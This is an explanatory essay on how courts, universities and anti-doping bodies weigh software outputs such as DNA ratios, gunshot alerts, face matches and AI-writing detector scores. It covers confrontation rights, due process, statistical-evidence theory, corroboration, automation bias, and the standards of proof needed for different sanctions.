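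*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) dealt more directly with machine output. A laboratory measured a driver's blood alcohol with an instrument and sent a colleague to testify in place of the analyst who had signed the report. The state's highest court had called the absent analyst a "mere scrivener" who copied down the instrument's result. The Supreme Court disagreed, again by five to four, because the analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal intact and that he had followed the required procedure. His colleague had not watched the test and couldn't say why the laboratory had since put the analyst on unpaid leave. Justice Sotomayor noted in a concurring opinion that the Court had not decided whether prosecutors could introduce raw machine output by itself.

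Prosecutors then turned to having an expert read an absent colleague's notes and present an "independent" opinion based on them. *Williams v. Illinois*, a 2012 decision with no majority opinion, encouraged some courts to allow this, on the theory that the notes only explained the expert's opinion. The Court rejected that theory in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a drug case. Justice Kagan reasoned that the notes could support the expert's opinion only if they were true, so prosecutors were in effect using them as proof. The Court sent the case back for Arizona's courts to consider whether the notes were testimonial.

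Prosecutors can't avoid the confrontation right by having a substitute expert repeat an absent analyst's testimonial statements. This rule helps the accused only if a person made a statement.

### Output that an analyst has adjusted

Courts generally hold that a machine makes no statement. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a laboratory's director interpreted blood-test data for the jury, and prosecutors did not call the three technicians who had operated the equipment. A federal appeals court held that the data came from the machine, not the technicians, and that a machine is not a witness. The reasoning is that cross-examination tests whether a person is lying, has forgotten something or saw it badly, and a machine can't take an oath or be usefully questioned about such things.

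This works less well when a person has shaped the result. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), another federal appeals court considered a dispute over whether agents had arrested a man on the US or Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth image with a marker at the place of arrest. The court reasoned that if someone had positioned and labeled the marker by hand, it would be that person's assertion, but it was not anyone's assertion because the program had placed it automatically from coordinates.

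The reprocessed gunshot location in *Rios* resembles a marker placed by hand, because it depended on the analyst's judgment about which sounds were echoes. If a colleague had presented the report in the analyst's place, *Smith* would probably have barred the testimony, because the analyst had prepared the report for a murder investigation.

A judge could check whether an analyst's adjustments influenced the result by having someone run the original data without them. If the result barely changes, calling the analyst to explain the adjustments would add little. If it changes substantially, the output includes the analyst's opinion, and the defense should be able to question that opinion. The same check works for DNA software when the number of contributors is disputed.

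Human involvement in producing a result doesn't always give the accused a right to confront someone. A ShotSpotter reviewer decides whether a noise was a gunshot, but *Weeden* held that the resulting summary was not testimonial because the data was meant to support an emergency response. Under the usual rule, a program that runs without human adjustment leaves no one to confront, even if its design is faulty, although *Wakefield* treated TrueAllele's inventor as the person making the statement. As laboratories automate more of their work, defendants therefore have fewer people to question, whether or not errors also fall.

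### Testing the software or questioning a person

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed ways to fill this gap in her 2017 article *Machine Testimony*. She argues that jurors who accept a machine's conclusion rely on its credibility much as they would rely on a witness's, so the defense needs comparable ways to attack it. She would let the defense test the program before trial to see how it responds to different inputs, and would also give the defense the machine's earlier outputs. The second proposal applies the idea behind the Jencks Act, a federal law that makes prosecutors hand over a witness's previous statements on the subject of their testimony.

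A system's earlier outputs can help the accused challenge its final one. In the *Simmons* case, a lawyer who saw only ShotSpotter's final classification of the noises wouldn't have known to ask why the system had first classified them as a helicopter.

In her written testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January 2026, Roth added that outside researchers should be able to get licenses to test a program. Some developers sell these licenses only to law enforcement laboratories, and others demand a veto over publication. Roth accepted that developers might charge a fee, and thought that source code would be necessary only in some cases. She did not call for Rule 707 to require disclosure, but proposed that judges count the absence of such information against the software's reliability.

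Some scholars doubt that cross-examination helps much with this kind of evidence. Edward Cheng and Alex Nunn argued in *Beyond the Witness* (2019) that the law concentrates on the person in the witness box when the real source of the evidence is a process. On their view, the other side learns more by examining and testing that process than by questioning a witness.

The ACLU's experience in Detroit supports them. It sued the city's police over a wrongful arrest and questioned a crime analyst who testified for the department about facial recognition. The analyst didn't know which algorithms the software used. Asked about the similarity score, he said there was "a number beneath the photos" and guessed at its meaning. The ACLU questioned five witnesses the department designated to answer questions about its use of the software, and still couldn't learn which version the department had used.

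Cross-examination can also miss fraud. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a Massachusetts drug laboratory, continued to testify after *Melendez-Diaz* while falsifying results. Her colleagues and supervisors noticed irregularities. In 2017 the state's courts dismissed more than 20,000 drug cases.

But testing a program can't show whether someone fed it the wrong photograph or told the analyst what answer to expect. Kaitlyn Stone, a lawyer who submitted testimony to the committee, argued that even if a process is generally reliable, somebody needs to explain how it produced the conclusion in this case. The Detroit testimony, for example, revealed that the people running the searches did not understand the results. Defendants need to be able to examine the program and question the people who used it, and access should come first so that their lawyers know what to ask. In *Rios* the analyst testified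 but would not disclose his method, so the defense had no good way to check his answers.

### Public hearings and private rules

The Sixth Amendment covers only criminal prosecutions. When a public university or government agency takes something from a person, the Constitution's guarantee of due process applies instead, and *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) supplies the usual test. A court weighs what the person could lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would help, and the government's interests, including the burden of more procedure.

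Suppose a public university has 50 contested AI-writing cases a year. Running the detector on each student's earlier essays takes an hour per case and prevents one wrongful finding a year. The university would spend 50 hours of staff time to prevent it, which is worthwhile if the penalty is expulsion but perhaps excessive if it is a warning. Obtaining and reviewing the detector's source code in every case would take far more time and rarely change the outcome.

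The Supreme Court let the government stop Eldridge's disability benefits before holding a full hearing, partly because the decision to stop them rested on medical reports that the Court considered fairly reliable. But he could see the evidence and answer it in writing before the benefits stopped. The case is therefore a poor precedent for an agency that wants to skip the hearing and also keep its evidence secret.

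In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that before suspending a student for up to ten days, a public school must normally at least tell the student the charge and, if the student denies it, explain the evidence and listen to the student's side. The Court did not require schools to allow lawyers or cross-examination for these short suspensions, but it said that longer ones might require more formal procedures.

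Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the accused in a serious university case must be allowed to cross-examine witnesses. *Doe v. Baum* (2018) concerned an accusation of sexual misconduct at the University of Michigan. The Sixth Circuit held that if a public university must choose between competing accounts, the accused or a representative must be able to question the accuser and other adverse witnesses. In *Haidak v. University of Massachusetts-Amherst* (2019), the First Circuit held that questioning by a neutral panel could be enough.

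*Baum* probably does little to help a student when the only evidence is a software flag. The Sixth Circuit wanted the decision-maker to observe witnesses' demeanor under questioning, and a detector has none. A student might use the ruling to question a lecturer who claims to recognize AI writing, but the lecturer can't explain the software's score. The approach in *Haidak* could help this student more, if the panel asks for the missing information and has the software tested.

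The constitutional rules don't bind private universities, testing companies or employers, which owe the accused whatever their contracts, their own procedures and ordinary statutes require. Orion Newby won against Adelphi because the university had broken its own code. A private university whose code required less disclosure might have followed it and still told him almost nothing.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

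EU data protection law gives people rights against private companies as well as public bodies. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes a February 2025 ruling on how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score suggesting very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

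The Court of Justice of the European Union held that someone subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a company can't just hand over a complex formula or a detailed account of every step. The company might instead say how far different data would have changed the result. A lender could tell an applicant that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment.

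Dun & Bradstreet had objected that the information was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this objection must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved. This procedure is much better for the individual than a blanket privilege, but it may mean that only an official examines the secret material. Under an American protective order, an expert working for the defense would examine it, and that expert would have more reason than an official to look for faults.

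The ruling also does little to establish whether a system is accurate. A credit agency could explain truthfully that an applicant's address lowered her score, without showing that people at such addresses repay less often. The expert whom the Vienna court appointed had wanted the company to go further and give CK the formula, the values assigned to her own data, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had treated her consistently. The Court of Justice left national authorities to weigh such requests against trade secrets and other people's privacy.

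### A student shown only a score

Suppose a university tells a student only that software scored their essay at 100% for AI writing. That notice doesn't explain what the percentage measures or how high a score has to be before the university acts. The university could easily share the full report and the exact file that the software assessed. These might reveal that the lecturer uploaded the wrong draft, or that much of the flagged text came from a template the department supplied.

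The panel and the student need the software's version and its measured false-positive rate, preferably for similar students and assignments. The student usually can't run a product that the vendor sells only to institutions, so the university would have to test it on the student's earlier work. The two sides should agree beforehand on which essays to use, so that neither picks only the ones that help its case. Source code would be nearly useless, because a classifier's behavior depends mostly on numbers it learned in training, which nobody can read like instructions.

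At a public university, the student could argue that a percentage alone is not the explanation of the evidence that *Goss* requires. At a private university, the argument would depend on the student handbook.

In the EU, the student could also ask for the data. The Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data, and so, very probably, is a detector's score for an essay. The right to an explanation is harder to use because it covers only fully automated decisions. If a panel really deliberates, its decision falls outside that right, unless a court extends *SCHUFA* and treats the score itself as the decision. A student could have a weaker right to an explanation because a panel reviewed the case, even if nobody on the panel knew how the software had reached 100%.

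## Whether a flag alone can justify a sanction

Even if a student can see and test everything behind the AI-detection score on an essay, a panel may still consider the score enough to find the student guilty. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about whether a number alone can prove a case, mostly using examples that don't involve software.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. The organizers sue one spectator, picked at random. The chance that this person sneaked in is 50.1%, which is more probable than not, so the organizers seem to have met the civil standard of proof. But by the same reasoning, they could win against every other spectator, including the 499 who paid.

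*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of another case, in which a bus injures someone. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts would readily rely on the witness but typically not on the market share, although the chance of a mistake is the same.

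A software flag shares features with both kinds of evidence. The software examined this person's essay or DNA, but a tribunal can judge how much to trust the result only from tests on other people.

### Causes, sensitivity and high probabilities

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that market-share evidence lacks a causal connection to the event. If the vehicle in an accident was blue, that would explain why a witness thinks it looked blue. But a company's market share would be the same whoever caused the accident, so a court relying on it would be right only by luck. Thomson thought a just verdict needs something closer to a guarantee, though she accepted that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics.

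Enoch and his co-authors call a finding "sensitive" if the court would probably not have made it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the market share would have been the same.

They don't think courts should pursue this quality for its own sake. They argue that someone choosing a legal system for their children should prefer the one that convicts fewer innocent people, even if its verdicts are less philosophically respectable. Their practical reason for wanting sensitive evidence is deterrence. Suppose 98% of a stadium crowd sneaked in, and courts convict on that figure alone. Someone still outside will face conviction whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one.

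Other writers reply that a high enough probability should suffice and that our discomfort is a bias. They argue that witnesses often make mistakes too, and that excluding good statistics means convicting more innocent people or acquitting more guilty ones. Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, defends the more moderate view that purely statistical proof is sometimes acceptable. He points out that if a DNA report indicated that your neighbor was almost certainly a murderer, you could avoid him without deciding that he was guilty, but a court has to convict or acquit.

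Courts already convict on DNA alone in some "cold hit" cases, in which police find a suspect only by searching a DNA database. A Missouri appeals court held in 2008 that a match could be enough to convict if the chance of another source was one in a quintillion and the DNA's location, quantity and type did not suggest casual contact.

### A DNA ratio and an essay score

Under all three approaches, a tribunal can accept a strong DNA ratio as proof of whose DNA is in a sample, once it has allowed for laboratory mistakes. If the suspect left the DNA, that would explain the match, which probably would not exist otherwise. In *R v. Watters*, an English appeals court overturned a conviction because the DNA evidence had not ruled out the defendant's brother. The evidence might have looked much the same if the brother was the culprit.

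The DNA on the family's bedding in *Johnston* also fails the sensitivity test as evidence of abuse, because it would probably have been there even if no abuse had occurred.

A detector's score for an essay is better evidence than a market share because AI writing can cause the patterns that the software detects, though a student's own formulaic style can cause them too. On Thomson's account, a witness's report of a cab is weaker evidence the more ordinary cars there are disguised as cabs, and the same reasoning applies here. The sensitivity test is whether the detector would have flagged this essay if this student had written it. Running the detector on the student's earlier work can help to answer that. The deterrence argument also applies, since a student whose honest work always gets flagged gains nothing by doing honest work.

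If a DNA program reports a ratio in the trillions for an innocent person, something has gone wrong that somebody can investigate, such as a swapped tube. A false flag on an essay may have no such explanation, because the detector makes some mistakes even when it works as advertised.

The puzzle also affects how panels should use base rates. Suppose half of a class cheated on an exam, and a proctoring flag has a likelihood ratio of 2. A flagged student is then 67% likely to have cheated, which satisfies the preponderance standard, but 50 of those percentage points come from the class's cheating rate. If 60% of the class had cheated, the panel could find against every student without any flags. Some scholars therefore judge evidence by its likelihood ratio instead of the final probability. That goes too far if it means ignoring a low base rate, which is often the best reason to doubt a flag.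 A sensible compromise is to let a low base rate help the accused but not let a high one make up for a weak flag. Lee-Stronach (2023), in *Just probabilities*, proposes a more general reconciliation, in which standards of proof are probability thresholds but the probabilities come from a causal analysis like Thomson's.

### Multiplying probabilities in *People v. Collins*

A panel may be tempted to turn several weak flags into strong evidence by multiplying their probabilities. The Supreme Court of California's decision in *People v. Collins* (1968) is the classic warning against this. In 1964 someone pushed an elderly woman to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with a blond ponytail, and one saw her get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and mustache. Malcolm and Janet Collins roughly fitted the description.

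The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that the probabilities of independent events can be multiplied. The prosecutor then supplied the probabilities himself, including one in ten for a partly yellow car and one in four for a man with a mustache. The product of the six figures was one in 12 million, and the jury convicted.

The court reversed Malcolm's conviction. Nobody had offered evidence for any of the six figures or shown that the characteristics were independent. Most men with beards also have mustaches, so counting both exaggerates how rare the combination is. If every bearded man had a mustache, the result would be one in 3 million.

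Even a figure of one in 12 million would not have meant that the Collinses were probably guilty. The court calculated that, among about 12 million couples, there was a more than 40% chance that at least one other couple fitted the description. At one in 3 million, the same calculation gives a chance of about 93%.

A university that runs three AI detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, has no basis for multiplying those rates and claiming a one-in-a-million chance of error. That calculation assumes the detectors make mistakes independently, but they may all be reacting to the same unusual style. DNA programs also multiply probabilities, but geneticists can check how far the genetic markers are independent using population data, which the university doesn't have for its detectors.

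### Face recognition as a lead

Treating a flag only as an investigative lead is one way to avoid relying on it alone. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, after a false facial recognition match in a theft investigation. They held him for thirty hours. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on such a match. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his lawsuit accused the detective of misleading the judge who issued the warrant by leaving facts out of the application.

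Police had what looked like corroboration, because someone had picked Williams out of a photo lineup. But that person had only seen the store's security video. Face recognition software selects people who resemble the culprit, so a witness may well pick an innocent candidate's photo for the same reason. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this a "rigged lineup" and says it led to each of Detroit's wrongful arrests involving the technology.

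The city settled in June 2024 and paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the main terms. Police may not arrest someone based solely on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they hold a lineup. The city also agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant, and a court can enforce the agreement for four years.

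A similar Maryland statute has, since October 2024, required police to have additional, independently obtained evidence before a face match can support probable cause. In the Kentucky case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, ID Tech reports that the judge also refused at this stage to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it gives officers elsewhere a financial reason to check a match.

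These rules came too late for some people and don't cover others. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that in July 2025 US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old woman, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports her allegation that police treated the facial recognition match as probable cause without corroborating it. No court has yet tested that claim.

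A rule that a flag can only serve as a lead suits face recognition because police can usually look for other evidence, such as phone records or an alibi. The rule is harder to apply to an essay, because there may be no other evidence of how it was written. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* describes a detector as defensible when used as a prompt to ask a better question. But if the student's answer does not settle the matter, a panel that follows the rule has to drop the case.

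### Corroboration that repeats the mistake

A corroboration rule allows the flag to count as evidence but requires other evidence to support it. Scottish criminal law has long had a general rule of this kind. Ross explains that the prosecution must prove the crucial facts from at least two independent sources, even if one witness alone would be convincing.

Independence from the flag is the difficult requirement for a second piece of evidence. The weight of that evidence depends on how often it would support the flag if the flag were wrong. The table uses invented rates to show how much this frequency changes the likelihood ratio the evidence adds.

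| Second piece of evidence | Supports a correct flag | Supports a wrong flag | Likelihood ratio it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with unrelated errors | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| Detector that misreads the same styles | 96% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Lineup, suspect found by other means | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Lineup, suspect found by face match | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Reviewer who hasn't seen the score | 80% | 20% | 4 |
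| Reviewer who has seen the score | 95% | 80% | 1.2 |

In the earlier example of a university that screens everyone, the first flag left a 48% chance that the student had cheated. A second flag from a detector with unrelated errors would raise this to about 99%, but one from a detector that makes mistakes on the same writing styles would raise it only to 59%. A panel could easily mistake the second situation for the first, because it sees two detectors agree in both.

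Good corroboration comes from a source other than the flag and could have contradicted it. The invented books in *Harris* are an example. In *Foster*, by contrast, the court treated ordinary movements near a parked car as support for the gunshot alert, although an officer who had not received the alert might not have found them suspicious.

### The Athlete Biological Passport

Anti-doping authorities have developed a way to use a statistical flag as the main evidence for a ban. The World Anti-Doping Agency introduced the Athlete Biological Passport in 2009. It tracks an athlete's blood over time, looking for the effects of doping instead of a banned substance. The measurements include hemoglobin, which carries oxygen, and the percentage of red blood cells that are newly made, called reticulocytes. One formula combines the two:

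OFF-score = hemoglobin in grams per liter − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

An athlete with hemoglobin of 150 and 1% reticulocytes has a score of 90. If the athlete puts stored blood back into their body, hemoglobin rises and the body makes fewer new red blood cells. With hemoglobin of 160 and 0.49% reticulocytes, the score is 118.

A Bayesian program checks whether such a change is unusual for this athlete. It starts with limits based on other people and adjusts them as the athlete's results accumulate. The program flags any result outside the range that should contain 99% of a clean athlete's values. About 1 in 100 clean results would therefore be flagged, which is far too many for a flag to justify a ban by itself.

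Next, an expert reviews the profile without knowing the athlete's name. If this expert thinks doping is likely, two more examine the profile, and the case continues only if all three agree. The athlete can then offer an explanation, such as illness or altitude training. The authority can bring a charge only if all three experts still agree after considering it. At the hearing, the authority has to prove doping to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

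The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals, has accepted this evidence since its first passport cases. In 2011 it banned the Italian cyclist Franco Pellizotti for two years, overturning an Italian tribunal that had cleared him. Arbitrators hear experts explain why the pattern fits doping, for example because hemoglobin rose just before a major race, and why the athlete's explanation does not account for it, rather than simply deferring to the program. They have also warned against the transposed conditional, in this case reasoning that doping must be likely because the values would be unlikely in a clean athlete.

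Critics object that the anti-doping side chooses the experts, and that the same experts judge the athlete's explanation after they have already concluded that doping is likely. The three experts' opinions are also not independent, because they all read the same chart and could all be wrong if a laboratory mishandled the samples. The passport also misses some doping. Michael Ashenden and colleagues reported in 2011 that they gave ten volunteers small, frequent doses of EPO, a hormone that stimulates red-cell production, and the software flagged none of them.

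The case of the Czech cyclist Roman Kreuziger shows that a sanction doesn't always follow when experts agree. A Czech panel cleared him in 2014, and the cycling federation and the World Anti-Doping Agency withdrew their appeal in 2015.

Universities could usefully copy the individual limits by comparing a disputed essay's score with the scores of the student's earlier work. Copying the expert review would be harder, because nobody can explain why a classifier flagged a paragraph in the way a hematologist can explain why blood doping lowers the reticulocyte count.

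### Whether reviewers correct the software

Each of these rules relies on people to notice when the software is wrong. Experiments suggest that people often follow it anyway, a tendency called automation bias.

In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no deliberate errors. All the doctors had been trained in using AI, so training alone did not stop the faulty advice from lowering their scores.

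Another 2025 experiment simulated a police face search. About 150 volunteers compared a picture of a culprit with three candidates. The researchers had randomly assigned the candidates high, medium or low confidence scores. The volunteers tended to think the candidate with the high score looked most like the culprit. Because the score had changed how they judged the faces, their agreement with it did not corroborate it.

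The order in which reviewers see the evidence and the flag seems to affect their accuracy. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to judge the guilt of fictional defendants with help from a system that was sometimes wrong. People who made their own judgment first were more accurate than people who saw the system's mistaken advice first. An institution can easily adopt this order by having someone assess the essay or video and write down a conclusion before opening the software's report.

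Human review doesn't always improve accuracy, even when reviewers are willing to disagree with the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Reviewers can overrule correct flags as well as approve wrong ones. None of these experiments involved real disciplinary panels, whose members may take more care because someone's career is at stake, or less because they have many cases to review. An institution can check whether its reviewers improve accuracy by slipping in some cases whose answers it already knows, as Uber could have done with its fraud reviewers.

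### Matching the proof to the sanction

How much evidence a panel should require depends on what it intends to do. In Thomson's example, someone asks you whether there is any cold chicken in the icebox. Remembering that you put some there this morning is good enough if a mistake would only mean a short walk for them. If a mistake would be terrible for them, you should get up and look.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a formula for this idea. A sanction is justified if

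odds of guilt > harm of punishing an innocent person ÷ harm of letting off a guilty one

If punishing an innocent person is as bad as letting a guilty one go, guilt only has to be more likely than not. If it is nine times as bad, the probability of guilt must exceed 90%. The table applies the formula to essays, using invented harm ratios and a base rate of 15%.

| Sanction | Ratio of harms | Probability of guilt needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
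|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised resubmission | 1 | 50% | 6 |
| Failing the course | 4 | 80% | 23 |
| Expulsion | 19 | 95% | 108 |

A detector with an average sensitivity of 97% and an average false-positive rate of 1% has a likelihood ratio of 97. If those averages apply to the student and AI use broke the rules of the assignment, a flag would justify failing the student but fall just short of justifying expulsion. Either assumption could be wrong, which is a good reason to require stronger evidence than the table indicates.

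Requiring more than a flag also does harm, because it lets off some guilty people. Suppose such a detector flags 1,000 essays, 940 of them correctly. The university requires corroboration, which it finds for 60% of the guilty students and 10% of the innocent ones. This rule protects 54 innocent students and lets off 376 guilty ones, or about seven for each one protected. By the harm ratios in the table, the rule is clearly worthwhile for expulsion but not for a supervised resubmission, where it would mostly benefit cheats. Some of the harm falls on honest students, who compete for grades and jobs with the people let off.

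Letting offenders go can do much more harm in criminal cases. Ross imagines a sexual assault in a secluded park, where the victim can't describe the attacker and a DNA match is the only evidence. A rule against convicting on DNA alone would make it impossible to convict many such attackers. If the chance of a mistake, including a laboratory mistake, is really tiny, that rule is hard to justify to the victim.

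Not everyone agrees that heavier sanctions should require stronger proof. A more serious accusation often increases the harm of wrongly clearing someone as well as the harm of wrongly punishing them. A medical student who cheats and is cleared, for example, could endanger patients. The required probability should therefore rise only if the harm of punishing an innocent person grows faster than the harm of clearing a guilty one. English civil courts reject a sliding scale. The House of Lords held in *Re B* (2008) that facts need only be more probable than not, however serious the allegation, partly because judges had found the alternative confusing. A university can avoid that confusion by publishing in advance what evidence it requires for each penalty.

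Panels may also misuse light penalties to settle cases they can't prove. A supervised resubmission does little harm to an honest student, who can write another essay. A formal warning may look just as mild, but if it stays on the record and makes the next penalty harsher, the panel should require the evidence it would need for that harsher penalty.
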